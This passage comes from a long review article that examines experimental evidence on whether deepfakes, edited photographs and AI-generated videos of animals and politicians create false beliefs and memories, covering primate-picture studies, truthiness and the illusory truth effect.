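People can reason that they would have heard about Will Smith starring in *The Matrix*, so the result applies more to deepfakes of well-known people than to generated animals. Every clip also came with a description, so the study measured the effect of adding footage to a description, but a wildlife clip in a social media feed may have hardly any text with it.

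### Invented political scandals

The film study confirmed an earlier result from Murphy and Flynn's *Deepfake false memories* (2022). In its two experiments, 682 people saw invented news stories as text alone, with a photograph, or with a deepfake video. Participants rated the deepfakes as convincing, and some later said they remembered the events, but the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats.

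Those experiments used deepfakes from the internet or made with face-swapping software. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked how much damage an amateur could do. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, a student with no specialised training or equipment made videos of plausible but invented scandals about Irish politicians. The 443 participants, all living in Ireland, encountered the scandals as video, synthetic audio or text. The videos planted false memories, but again they were not consistently more effective than text.

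In a larger study at the same university, more than 2,000 people looked at a series of news stories that included a fake one about a leading Irish politician and housing. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* gives the rate of false memories as 23% for deepfake videos and 22% for text. After the researchers told people to expect fakes, 78% identified the deepfake and 83% identified the written version.

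These experiments agree well with one another, but they all come from Gillian Murphy and her colleagues and all concern public figures. They also test for a different kind of error than Pataranutaporn's experiment did. Murphy's participants had to decide whether an event had happened, and a single sentence is enough to describe a scandal or a new film. Pataranutaporn's participants had to recall visual details of a picture, and no group received the false details in words. His results therefore don't contradict Murphy's. They show that edited pictures can distort memory, but not whether a caption saying "no sign of melting" would have distorted it as much.

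### Twenty-two studies of deepfakes

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched five databases for research on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. They started with 2,004 papers, most of which were speculative or off-topic, and kept 22.

Only two of the 22 studies dealt with memory, and both were Murphy's. She also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on her results. Eight studies found effects on beliefs, mainly about politicians and celebrities, or about whether the news can be trusted. Four dealt with behaviour, but they measured things like whether people intended to share a video rather than what they later did.

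Ching and colleagues judged much of this work to be poor. Most of the studies had no comparison group that received the same falsehood in another form, so any effect could have come from the story rather than the video. Of the six that did compare formats, two found deepfakes more credible than text, two found they were not, and the other two were the memory studies. The videos varied in realism, and only four of the 20 experiments reported checking whether viewers found them convincing. When an experiment without that check finds no effect, an unconvincing deepfake may be the reason.

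The material is also old. The review covers papers published up to April 2024, and the deepfakes in them are older still. Current generators make far better video, so the finding that face-swaps from several years ago were no more effective than text may not hold for today's clips.

The review also covers little about nature. Ching and colleagues searched for the word "deepfake" and left out terms such as "AI generated videos" because these would have brought in too many irrelevant papers, so they could have missed a study of generated animals or floods. The deepfakes they found typically put one person's face on another's body or changed what somebody appeared to say.

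### A week later

None of the 22 studies tested people again after a delay. Ching and colleagues consider this one of the largest gaps because of the sleeper effect, in which a person who sees a dubious message at first remembers both the message and the reason to doubt it, but can later remember the message without the reason. If that happened with a labelled clip of a leopard and a dog, the viewer would remember the animals and forget the label, and an experiment that ended after ten minutes would not detect it.

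Some later studies have included a delay, but none fills this gap. For their study of homemade deepfakes, Murphy's team followed up 300 people after telling them which stories were false, and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. The result is reassuring about the ethics of such experiments, but it cannot show how long a false memory lasts when nobody corrects it.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. The deepfakes lowered participants' opinions of the politicians shown, but most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the week. The experiment measured attitudes rather than memories, and annoyance with a politician may well fade faster than a false idea about what an animal does.

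False memories that come from words can last at least a week. In a companion to the picture experiment, described by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. Those who discussed the crime with an AI chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and the number was the same a week later. In the picture experiment, the researchers tested people's memories only once.

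No replication of the picture experiment seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. One recent result suggests that people may remember AI-generated images less well than real ones. *Remembering the Unreal* (Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 198 people. Participants could not tell AI-made faces from real ones, but they later recognised the AI-made faces less reliably and more often claimed to have seen AI-made faces that they had not been shown. People are especially good at recognising faces, so the finding may not extend to pictures of animals such as leopards.

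Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) ran the delayed test closest to the topic of the natural world, using AI-generated pictures of animals, accidents and natural disasters. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, they paired 20 such pictures with false headlines, told 212 people which headlines were false, and tested them a week later. How realistic someone had found a picture did not predict how well they remembered the correction. But the researchers asked only whether each headline had been true or false, not whether participants remembered seeing the event on the news.

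## Experiments on what pictures make people believe about animals

Most of the experiments directly about beliefs about nature are older than generative AI, and most of them concern primates. For decades, advertisers and film-makers dressed young chimpanzees in clothes and trained them to act like people, and zoo scientists suspected that this gave the public wrong ideas about the species. A 2008 survey by Stephen Ross of Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago and his colleagues supported the suspicion. *Use of “Entertainment” Chimpanzees in Commercials Distorts Public Perception* (Schroepfer, Rosati and colleagues, 2011) recounts that a third of the people who knew that gorillas and orangutans were endangered did not say the same of chimpanzees. Their most common reason was that chimpanzees were often on television and so were unlikely to be endangered.

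### The same chimpanzee with and without a man

To test whether the pictures caused the belief, which a survey cannot show, Ross, Vreeman and Lonsdorf (2011) ran an experiment in *Specific Image Characteristics Influence Attitudes about Chimpanzee Conservation and Use as Pets*. They used Photoshop to put the same adolescent chimpanzee into 48 pictures. The chimpanzee appeared with or without a shirt, alone or next to a man who did not touch it, against a blank background, an office, a zoo enclosure or a jungle. Each version came as a photograph, a cartoon and a pencil drawing. A survey company sent one picture to each of 1,203 people across the United States and asked them about the state of wild chimpanzee populations.

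People who saw the man were 35.5% more likely, in relative terms, to think that wild populations were stable or healthy. Ross and colleagues report a test statistic of 11.9, which, with about 600 people in each group, corresponds to a gap of roughly ten percentage points in the share who held this false belief. A gap of 35.5 points would have produced a statistic well above 100.

The paper also reports this result in two ways that are not equivalent. In the abstract, people who saw the man were 35.5% more likely to call the populations stable or healthy, but in the results they were 35.5% less likely to call them endangered or declining. The researchers used logistic regression, which compares odds, so the figure probably means that the odds of answering "endangered or declining" were 35.5% lower. For example, if 75% of those who saw the chimpanzee alone had given that answer, about 66% of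 those who saw the man would have given it.

The man's presence also made people 30.3% more likely to find chimpanzees appealing as pets. The office background also seemed to make people think wild populations were healthier, but this result is less certain because the differences between the four backgrounds were not significant overall. The shirt made no significant difference.

Ross and colleagues found that the choice between photograph, cartoon and drawing did not significantly change people's answers overall. They do not report whether the man had as much effect in the drawings as in the photographs. If he did, then viewers' beliefs did not depend on thinking that a real chimpanzee had stood next to a real man, because nobody takes a pencil drawing for a record of a real event.

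The results show that two pictures of a chimpanzee led to different beliefs. But because everyone in the experiment saw a picture, the results don't show whether the picture with the man made people less accurate than seeing no picture would have.

### Chimpanzees in commercials

Schroepfer's team used video and disguised their experiments as marketing research. Students and others at Duke University watched advertisements for products such as Coca-Cola and toothpaste, with two and a half minutes of chimpanzees among them. Some saw an appeal by the Jane Goodall Institute about the threats to chimpanzees, and some saw footage of wild chimpanzees behaving naturally. The rest saw three commercials in which chimpanzees attended job interviews, danced to music and worked in an office. The researchers ran the experiment with 36 people and then again, with some changes to the questions, with 133.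 These are results from the larger experiment:

| | Conservation appeal | Wild footage | Commercials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said chimpanzees are endangered | 98% | 53% | 40% |
| Knew how many remain in the wild | 84% | 53% | 58% |
| Knew how big an adult is | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| Said people should have the right to buy and keep one | 9% | 12% | 35% |
| Agreed that primates make good pets (1 to 5) | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
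| Gave money to an African wildlife charity | 23% | 14% | 7% |

The wild footage is the fairest comparison for the commercials, since neither told viewers anything about conservation. Fewer people who saw the commercials than who saw the wild footage said that chimpanzees were endangered, and the gap was similar in the smaller experiment (33% against 50%). But when the researchers combined this question with the one about numbers in the wild, the two groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. Schroepfer and colleagues write that the commercials led viewers to overestimate the wild population, yet in the larger experiment these viewers chose the correct number slightly more often than those who saw the wild footage.

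The groups differed most clearly on whether people should have the right to own a chimpanzee, which is an opinion about what the law should allow. The commercials group was no more inclined than the others to think that primates make good pets. In the smaller experiment, it did score worse than the wild-footage group on questions about chimpanzees as pets, but each group had only about 12 people.

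The conservation appeal had a much larger effect than the commercials. It stated outright that chimpanzees were under threat, and nearly everyone who watched it learned this. Almost half of those who watched footage of wild chimpanzees for the same length of time did not know it afterwards.

### Monkeys, lemurs and zoo photographs

In *Impact of Visual Context on Public Perceptions of Non-Human Primate Performers*, Leighty, Valuska and colleagues (2015) tested whether the chimpanzee results extend to smaller primates. They showed 1,144 visitors to Lincoln Park Zoo a composite picture of a capuchin monkey, a squirrel monkey or a ring-tailed lemur. The animal was in an office or a forest, either alone or with a person touching it. When it was in the office with a person, 26% of visitors said they would consider getting one as a pet, compared with 16% or 17% for the other three versions.

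Neither the person nor the office, however, made a significant difference to whether visitors thought the species was endangered. Of those who gave a definite answer, between 81% and 90% thought it was. The figure was lowest for the office with a person, as expected from the chimpanzee study, but the gap could be chance. Leighty and colleagues suggest that public discussion of conservation may have led people to assume that all primates are endangered. Visitors who wanted the animal as a pet were nearly twice as likely to think it was not endangered, but this correlation does not show that the picture changed anyone's belief.

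For *Human Positioning in Close-Encounter Photographs and the Effect on Public Perceptions*, an Australian team (Shaw, McLeod and colleagues, 2021) photographed a kangaroo, a parrot, a python and a leaf insect. Each animal appeared alone, with a person about a metre away, with a person about 30 centimetres away, and with a person touching it. Among 1,619 members of the public, agreement that the animal would make a good pet rose as the person got closer. Compared with the animal alone, the odds of stronger agreement were 1.29 times as high at a metre, 1.42 times at 30 centimetres and 1.56 times when the person touched the animal.

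The species of animal affected people's answers more than its distance from the person in the picture. The odds of agreeing that the animal would make a good pet were over four times as high for the parrot as for the kangaroo, no doubt partly because many people keep parrots. Among 963 members and online followers of zoos, agreement did not rise steadily as the person got closer to the animal. Only 16% of this group thought the animal they saw would make a good pet, compared with 28% of the public.

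Other zoo studies found no such effect. Spooner and Stride (2021), in *Animal-human two-shot images*, showed zoo visitors pictures of people with animals in a zoo. According to Shaw and colleagues, these visitors were unlikely to want the animal as a pet and were more willing to donate to its conservation. Shaw's team suggests that people with a connection to zoos respond differently from the general public, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Leighty's participants were zoo visitors too. The setting may also matter, since a person in a zoo could be a keeper, while a monkey in an office looks like a pet.

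Another negative result comes from *Younger generations are more interested than older generations in having non-domesticated animals* (Cronin, Leahy and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed people in the United States using pictures of sloths and pythons that visitors could realistically take at zoos and tourist attractions. According to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Photos of Animals Affect the Way We Think* (2022), the background made no difference to whether people wanted the animal as a pet, but younger people were far keener than older ones. The zoo suspects that younger people have seen more pictures of these animals with humans on social media, but the survey did not test this. *Gender and Age, but Not Visual Context, Impact Wildlife Attitudes* (Alba, Ferrie and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, reported that the visual context of sloth and python pictures did not affect attitudes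 to wildlife either.

In *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes*, Thomas-Walters, McNulty and Veríssimo (2019) found 38 papers that tested how people respond to pictures of animals. They conclude that showing animals with humans generally has a negative effect, but that the wider evidence on animals in popular culture is inconclusive and often missing. About two thirds of the papers studied still images, nearly three quarters came from North America and Europe, and many could not separate cause from correlation.

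The review also makes the findings on endangered status look more consistent than they are. Thomas-Walters and colleagues cite both Ross and Leighty for the claim that people are less likely to think primates are threatened when the animals are shown near a human, but Leighty's team found no significant effect. Only the chimpanzee photographs clearly changed a belief about the state of a wild population. There is stronger evidence that pictures affect how appealing animals seem as pets, but wanting a pet monkey is not itself a factual error, even if it often rests on one.

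### Facts that the picture does not state

None of these pictures contained a false statement. Ross's composite showed a man and a chimpanzee standing side by side and did not indicate how many chimpanzees live in Africa. Viewers who concluded that there were plenty must have inferred this from something else.

Ross and colleagues suggest that viewers took the picture as a sign that people and chimpanzees are often together and that this is safe. This could easily lead viewers to think that chimpanzees are easy to handle and might suit a home. The results for the zoo background fit this explanation. Viewers who saw wire mesh and artificial climbing structures, which imply that the animal has to be kept apart from people, were the least likely to find chimpanzees appealing as pets.

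Judging an animal's abundance from a picture takes a further inference. People expect society to protect rare animals, so they may assume that an animal shown in an office or a commercial cannot be rare. Respondents who explained their answers in the 2008 survey reasoned in much this way. This reasoning is sensible when every picture of a chimpanzee requires a real one, because animals that are easy to obtain then tend to appear more often. Generated pictures break that connection, since software can produce a thousand clips of a nearly extinct species.

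Accurate films can also lead to false inferences. In Schroepfer's smaller experiment, only a third of those who watched the conservation appeal correctly answered a question about where in the United States it was illegal to keep a chimpanzee, compared with 67% and 75% in the other groups. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think viewers of the appeal assumed it was illegal to keep an endangered animal as a pet, but only 23 states fully banned it at the time. In the larger experiment, viewers of the appeal did not extend what they had learned to other apes. Half said gorillas were endangered, hardly more than in the other groups.

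This account of how people reason is plausible, but the experiments did not test its individual steps. The researchers measured participants' final beliefs without asking how they had reached them. Participants might simply have felt warmer towards an animal that looked at ease with people, and so answered every question about it more positively. The researchers also did not ask where the animals live. A generated clip of a leopard in a suburban garden might well suggest that leopards are common in suburbs or gentle with dogs, but the evidence for such inferences comes from questions about pets and endangered species.

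### Adding a true caption

An accurate caption can fail to change what viewers infer from a picture. *Effects of captions on viewers' perceptions of images depicting human−primate interaction*, by Freund, Cronin and colleagues, tested the advice that scientists who post pictures of themselves with primates should explain the context. The team made mock Instagram posts showing a person near a wild gorilla, or a gloved hand holding a slender loris, a small nocturnal primate from Asia. According to *Wildlife selfies harm animals*, an article by team members in The Conversation, some posts had a plain caption such as "Me with a mountain gorilla". Other captions added that researchers observed the gorillas, or caught and handled the lorises, safely and humanely, with proper training and permits.

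Among the 2,977 participants, those who saw the longer captions agreed more strongly that the post showed research, so they had taken the captions in. But the captions had no significant effect on whether people wanted the animal as a pet or on their answers about its conservation status. More than 56% of those who saw the gorilla, and more than 59% of those who saw the loris, said they would have one as a pet, that it would make a good pet, or both.

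These high percentages do not show how much harm the pictures did, because the researchers do not report a comparison with pictures of the animals alone. Explaining why a person was in the picture was not enough, but the captions never mentioned pets or the number of animals left. A caption that said "gorillas are endangered and dangerous to keep" might have done better, as the conservation appeal did in Schroepfer's experiment.

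Captions that do discuss pets have had little effect either, though the evidence is limited. Riddle and MacKay (2020), in *Social Media Contexts Moderate Perceptions of Animals*, showed 211 people the same short looping video of a cotton-top tamarin, a small monkey, on a mock Facebook page. The text and comments either favoured or opposed keeping exotic pets. The text's position made no difference to whether people thought the tamarin would make a suitable pet, but only 11.4% thought so, which left little room for the opposing text to lower the figure. The tamarin was also alone on a branch, so the experiment does not show whether words can undo an impression created by a person in the picture.

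### Cartoons, documentaries and explainer videos

Children also draw conclusions about animals that a film does not state. In *Young Children's Inductive Inferences Within Animals*, Tarłowski and Rybska (2021) randomly assigned 75 five-year-olds in Warsaw to watch about 20 minutes of either the cartoon *Rango*, in which desert animals talk and act like people, or a nature documentary about desert animals. Neither film dealt with what is inside animals' bodies.

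The children then learned that lizards have "axons" inside, which the researcher described as little tubes that carry information. On a sheet of 30 photographs, they marked everything else they thought had axons. Across all the categories, the cartoon group marked an average of 51% and the documentary group 39%. The two groups were about equally unlikely to mark people, plants or objects, so the difference came entirely from non-human animals.

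Tarłowski and Rybska suggest that young children think an animal's behaviour comes from something inside it, so when a chameleon, a bird and a mouse behave alike, children conclude that they are alike inside. A simpler possibility is that the cartoon made the animals seem more similar in general. Because every group watched a film, the documentary may have made children more cautious, rather than the cartoon making them less cautious.

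The broader answers were correct, because all the animals on the sheet, including the snail and the butterfly, have axons, the long fibres of nerve cells. The experiment is good evidence that how animals behave on screen changes what children infer about their bodies, but it does not show that a cartoon gives children false beliefs. Tarłowski and Rybska also cite research in which children knew that the human abilities of storybook animals do not carry over to real ones. Children have much less reason to make that distinction when they watch a realistic clip of an animal doing something unlikely.

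Thomas-Walters and colleagues describe a study of Greek 12-year-olds in which an unnarrated documentary about insects improved environmental knowledge more than a traditional one. Nobody has explained this result, but it suggests that viewers can learn facts from footage alone, and there is no obvious reason why the footage would have to be genuine.

When a video states something false, people can learn it quickly. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested 149 trainee primary-school teachers in Germany, most of whom had taken no physics in their last three years at school. Each trainee watched one of two videos about force, both just over two minutes long, with the same drawings and narrator. One video was correct, while the other wrongly taught that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out.

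Before and after watching, the students answered nine questions, each with two correct answers and two that fitted the misconception.

| | Misconception answers chosen, before | After | Correct answers chosen, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video | 34% | 65% | 48% | 50% |
| Correct video | 33% | 35% | 45% | 63% |

The misleading video nearly doubled the share of misconception answers without reducing the share of correct ones, so many students seem to have added the false idea to what they already knew. The two groups were equally confident that they had understood the topic and that the explanation was sound.

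This is a large effect for such a short video, but it came from false claims in the narration, and many animal clips have no narration. The students may also have trusted the videos because they were part of a university study, as Kulgemeyer and Wittwer acknowledge. And the misconception fits everyday experience, since a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling. A leopard that settles down next to a dog may seem just as natural to viewers who know animals mainly as pets. Thomas-Walters and colleagues mention American students who responded warmly to a picture of a coyote lying on a bed, perhaps because it reminded them of a dog.

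### Generated animals and landscapes

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people AI-generated animals or landscapes and measured what they believed about the species or the place afterward. Guo, Zhong and Hu came close with their false headlines, but did not ask what people concluded from the pictures themselves. AI-made wildlife clips now circulate widely, but the expectation that they create false beliefs rests mostly on studies of Photoshop composites and of films with trained or cartoon animals.

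The closest recent work on natural events is about disasters. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,580 people in total, that used AI-generated pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes in appeals for climate action. Compared with text alone, realistic pictures made people feel more fearful and sad, but also more pressured and resistant. In the first two experiments these reactions roughly cancelled out, and the realistic pictures did not significantly change people's willingness to make sacrifices for the climate.

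In the third experiment, people who saw an unlabelled picture and suspected that AI had made it, or were unsure, were less willing to make sacrifices. The researchers did not assign that suspicion at random, so the suspicious viewers may already have differed from the others. Bünzli and Eppler measured feelings, trust and willingness to act, but did not ask participants how often such floods happen, how high the water rises or which places are at risk.

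## Whether video misleads more than pictures or text

Experiments that present the same claim in different media suggest that video can make people somewhat more willing to believe that an event happened, but does much less to change what they think about the subject. Most of these experiments concern politics. People who worry about generated video usually assume that realism and movement make a falsehood more convincing. If so, the leopard clip should mislead more viewers than a still of the same scene, and the still more than a sentence saying that leopards get on with dogs.

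### The same message as video and as a transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested messages from 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch a short video, read a transcript that also described the main visual details, or receive nothing. Forty-eight of the clips were political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The other 24 were popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, some of them not political, such as a demonstration of why people should wash their hands.

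People who had watched or read a message rated how strongly they believed that the event in it had happened. For one clip, they rated whether Bernie Sanders had actually said that public colleges should be free. Everyone also rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim, in this case that public colleges should be free.

| Advantage of video over transcript (standard deviations) | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
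|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the main claim | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Video increased belief in the event by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a transcript, so the average viewer believed in the event more firmly than about 60% of readers. The effect on agreement was 0.08 standard deviations, which puts the average viewer above about 53% of readers, where 50% would mean no difference. Across all 72 messages, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief in the event.

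Reading a transcript also raised agreement compared with receiving nothing, by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips, so video roughly doubled a small effect. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is a dull way to present a written argument, and that a good article might narrow the gap between text and video.

The clips were real advertisements and popular videos, not fabrications made for the experiment. Viewers who trusted footage of Sanders more than a transcript of his words had good reason to, because footage has usually been harder to fake. The experiment shows how much more people trust video than text, but viewers will trust a fake that much only if they don't notice anything wrong with it.

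### Invented scandals and AI-made scenarios

Fakes have not always had this advantage. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. They tested them in late 2020 on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Participants looked at an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary, and some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who watched it, 44% of those who heard it and 42% of those who read it. Opinions of Warren fell slightly more after the video than after the audio or text, but the difference was not significant.

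Flaws in the 2020 deepfakes may have cancelled out the trust people usually place in video. Or people may have judged the scandal mainly by whether it seemed in character for Warren, which they could do equally well in any medium. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a second task suggests that plausibility matters a good deal. The same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Eighty-nine per cent spotted a fake in which Donald Trump resigned before the election, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. A leopard lying down on a lawn may seem just as plausible to someone who doesn't know how leopards treat dogs.

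Video made with newer software has not clearly had stronger effects than text or pictures. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint about survey research in international relations, compared four ways of presenting a scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone and a short text. The video's effects on emotions and policy preferences were indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. The video and both long texts outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than movement. However, the experiment tested video as a way of making survey scenarios more immersive, and did not test whether people would mistake it for real footage.

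Other experiments do find a stronger effect for video. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants on invented sex, corruption and prejudice scandals. Fake videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while fake text did not. Deepfakes did no measurably more damage than fake videos made with conventional editing.

Murphy and colleagues found that homemade deepfakes of Irish politicians had no consistent advantage over text in planting false memories, but the detailed figures are less reassuring. PsyPost reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, compared with 14% after homemade audio or video and 25% after a deepfake made with a paid service. The 25% is a rough estimate because participants were divided between several formats and two stories, but it suggests that better fakes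 may plant more false memories.

### Realism and apparent evidence

Guo, Zhong and Hu's experiment, which paired AI-generated pictures with false headlines, bears more directly on realism. Participants first rated how realistic each picture was, then read its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Later they rated how much they believed the headline. All ratings were on scales from 0 to 10. Each extra point of realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more. How surprising people found the picture made no difference. Average belief was 4.14 for the false headlines and 4.81 for true headlines with real photographs, so people were not good at telling true headlines from false ones.

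These are correlations, because Guo and colleagues did not show the same headline with a more realistic picture, a less realistic one and no picture. Some people may be more trusting, and so rate pictures as realistic and headlines as true. The subject of a picture may also affect both ratings, because a flooded street looks more realistic than a flying whale and makes a more believable headline.

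Rating the pictures may have made people more careful. Another 150 people judged the headlines without rating the pictures first. They believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41) and the true ones about as much.

*Visualizing pathogens* varied realism by putting either schematic or realistic pictures of disease-causing microbes beside a text. People found the realistic pictures more credible, but did not find the information next to them significantly more credible. If this applies to wildlife, a realistic picture may persuade people of what an animal looks like without making them believe what the caption adds.

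In an experiment on science teaching, people learned as much from a video with a synthetic face and voice as from the original, though they rated its message as less credible. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 American adults a video of about seven minutes on viruses such as measles and Zika. Some saw the original presenter, while others saw a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. People who saw the version with both rated the message's credibility at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 6.18 for the original, and 54% of them thought someone had altered the video, compared with 14% for the original.

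Wegmann and colleagues used software from 2023, and current tools would probably leave fewer visible flaws. All the facts were true and stated in the narration, so the experiment did not test what viewers learn from the pictures themselves. It does show that people can doubt how a video is presented and still absorb its content. But the tests measured correct answers rather than belief, and a viewer can answer correctly by repeating what a presenter said without believing it.

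### Photographs that provide no evidence

A photograph can make a claim seem truer even if it offers no evidence for it. For example, people are more likely to accept the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when it appears with a picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts. Psychologists call this effect "truthiness", a word they borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

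In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues tested whether photographs affect how people judge claims, in three experiments with 628 people in total. Participants judged 24 difficult claims as quickly as they could. A third of the claims came with a related photograph, a third with an unrelated one (such as a rubbish bin beside a claim about nuts) and a third with none. People were slightly more inclined to answer "true" when a claim had a related photograph than when it had none, with an effect size (Cohen's d) between 0.13 and 0.20, where 0.2 is conventionally small. Unrelated photographs made no difference.

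Unlike most research in this area, these experiments included facts about nature, such as that cactuses can reproduce without fertilisation (parthenogenesis). That makes them closer to the leopard clip than the political studies are, although they used real, unedited photographs.

According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a related picture makes a claim easier to process. The photograph of a cactus helps people think of and picture cactuses, and they mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is true. The effect does not seem to depend on people trusting photographs as evidence. In early experiments with claims that little-known celebrities were alive or dead, a few descriptive words increased belief in these claims roughly as much as a photograph did.

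The effect also depends on contrast between claims. It disappeared when Newman and colleagues showed each person only one type of claim (with related photographs, with unrelated ones or with none). People seem to notice that a claim is easy to process only when they also see harder ones. A wildlife video may therefore gain nothing from this effect in a feed where every post is a video, whereas an illustrated post among plain text posts might benefit.

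The Jury Expert's *The truthiness of visual evidence* (2013) reports that the effect lasted for up to two days, but some other studies have not found it. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) tested 242 people in Norway and Germany in three experiments. Adding an uninformative picture raised truth ratings by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a six-point scale, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers designed the experiments to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed one as small as Newman's. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, also found that such photographs did not increase "true" answers in a test of memory for an event.

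### Seeing it again

Repetition has a stronger effect than an uninformative picture. People tend to judge a claim as truer after encountering it repeatedly, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and rate them on something other than truth, such as how interesting they are. Later they judge the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones, and on average they rate the repeated statements as truer.

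The usual explanation is again ease of processing. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that repeated information is easier to process, and that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) collected 182 studies of the illusory truth effect, with 31,184 participants.

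Nadarevic and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the effect of repetition at about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the average they cite for uninformative photographs (0.23). In their own experiments, repetition raised truth ratings from 4.11 to 4.28 in Norway and from 3.48 to 3.73 in Germany. People trusted credible sources more overall, but repetition raised ratings whether the source was credible, doubtful or not given.

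Until recently, nearly all of this research used words. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed people a mix of genuine and AI-generated images, and later asked them to judge the credibility of some of these images alongside new ones. People found the repeated images more credible, whether they were genuine or AI-generated. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* describes the study as the first to show this effect for images.

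The finding is about how credible people judged a picture to be, not what they concluded about its subject. The researchers repeated the same images, whereas someone scrolling through a feed is more likely to see different clips that tell a similar story. Nadarevic and colleagues note that familiarity with a statement's meaning affects perceived truth more reliably than familiarity with its appearance. Ten different clips of leopards befriending dogs might therefore reinforce the same false belief, but the experiment with repeated images did not test this.

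Repeated falsehoods may also make the truth less believable. In Nadarevic's fourth experiment, people rated a headline as less true if they had earlier seen a similar one that conflicted with it. A viewer used to seeing friendly leopards could likewise find it harder to believe a report that leopards prey on dogs.

However, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no illusory-truth effect when people focused on accuracy while processing claims. Few people are likely to watch animal clips with that focus.

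### Which outcome matters for facts about nature

Much of the disagreement about video comes from treating belief, attitudes, memory and sharing as the same thing. The political experiments clearly distinguish belief from attitudes. Someone can be certain that Sanders said public colleges should be free and still think the policy is a bad idea, so belief can increase a lot without a similar increase in agreement.

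Believing that an event happened is harder to separate from being persuaded of a general claim when the subject is animals. Someone who believes that a leopard really lay down beside a dog has a reason to think that leopards can be gentle with dogs, whereas footage of a speech is not evidence that the speaker is right. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation for belief in events, and this may therefore matter more for wildlife than its smaller advantage for persuasion. A sceptical viewer could still treat the leopard as an exception, and no experiment seems to have measured how often people generalise from a single clip.

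The handwashing demonstration is probably the closest Wittenberg's experiment came to testing a claim about nature. The COVID-19 clips as a whole raised agreement by only 0.11 standard deviations more than transcripts did, with few differences between political and non-political clips. But viewers can't see a virus coming off somebody's hands, so they have to take the presenter's word for it. A transcript would be a poorer substitute for footage of a leopard's behavior or a flood's height, which viewers can judge for themselves.

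Attitudes are a poor guide to factual belief. The deepfakes that Petrova describes lowered opinions of politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Video can also change feelings about the environment without misleading anyone. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports a British experiment with climate fiction. People who watched a story felt happier than those who read it and were better able to imagine alternatives to the status quo, but neither result shows that they had learned anything false.

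Memory matters mainly to whether misleading effects last, and neither the film-remake experiment nor the one with AI-edited pictures showed that video clearly produced more false memories. People can keep a false belief about leopards after forgetting the clip, so a useful test would ask them about leopards a month later without mentioning the clip.

Sharing affects how many people see a false claim, and how often. Video made people only slightly more willing to share a message in Wittenberg's study, which measured stated intentions rather than actual sharing. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to share deepfakes than conventionally edited videos or fake audio. Even a small difference could add up on a large platform, because each share can reach people who have already seen the clip, and seeing it again may make it more credible to them.

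## AI-made wildlife clips and altered photographs in circulation

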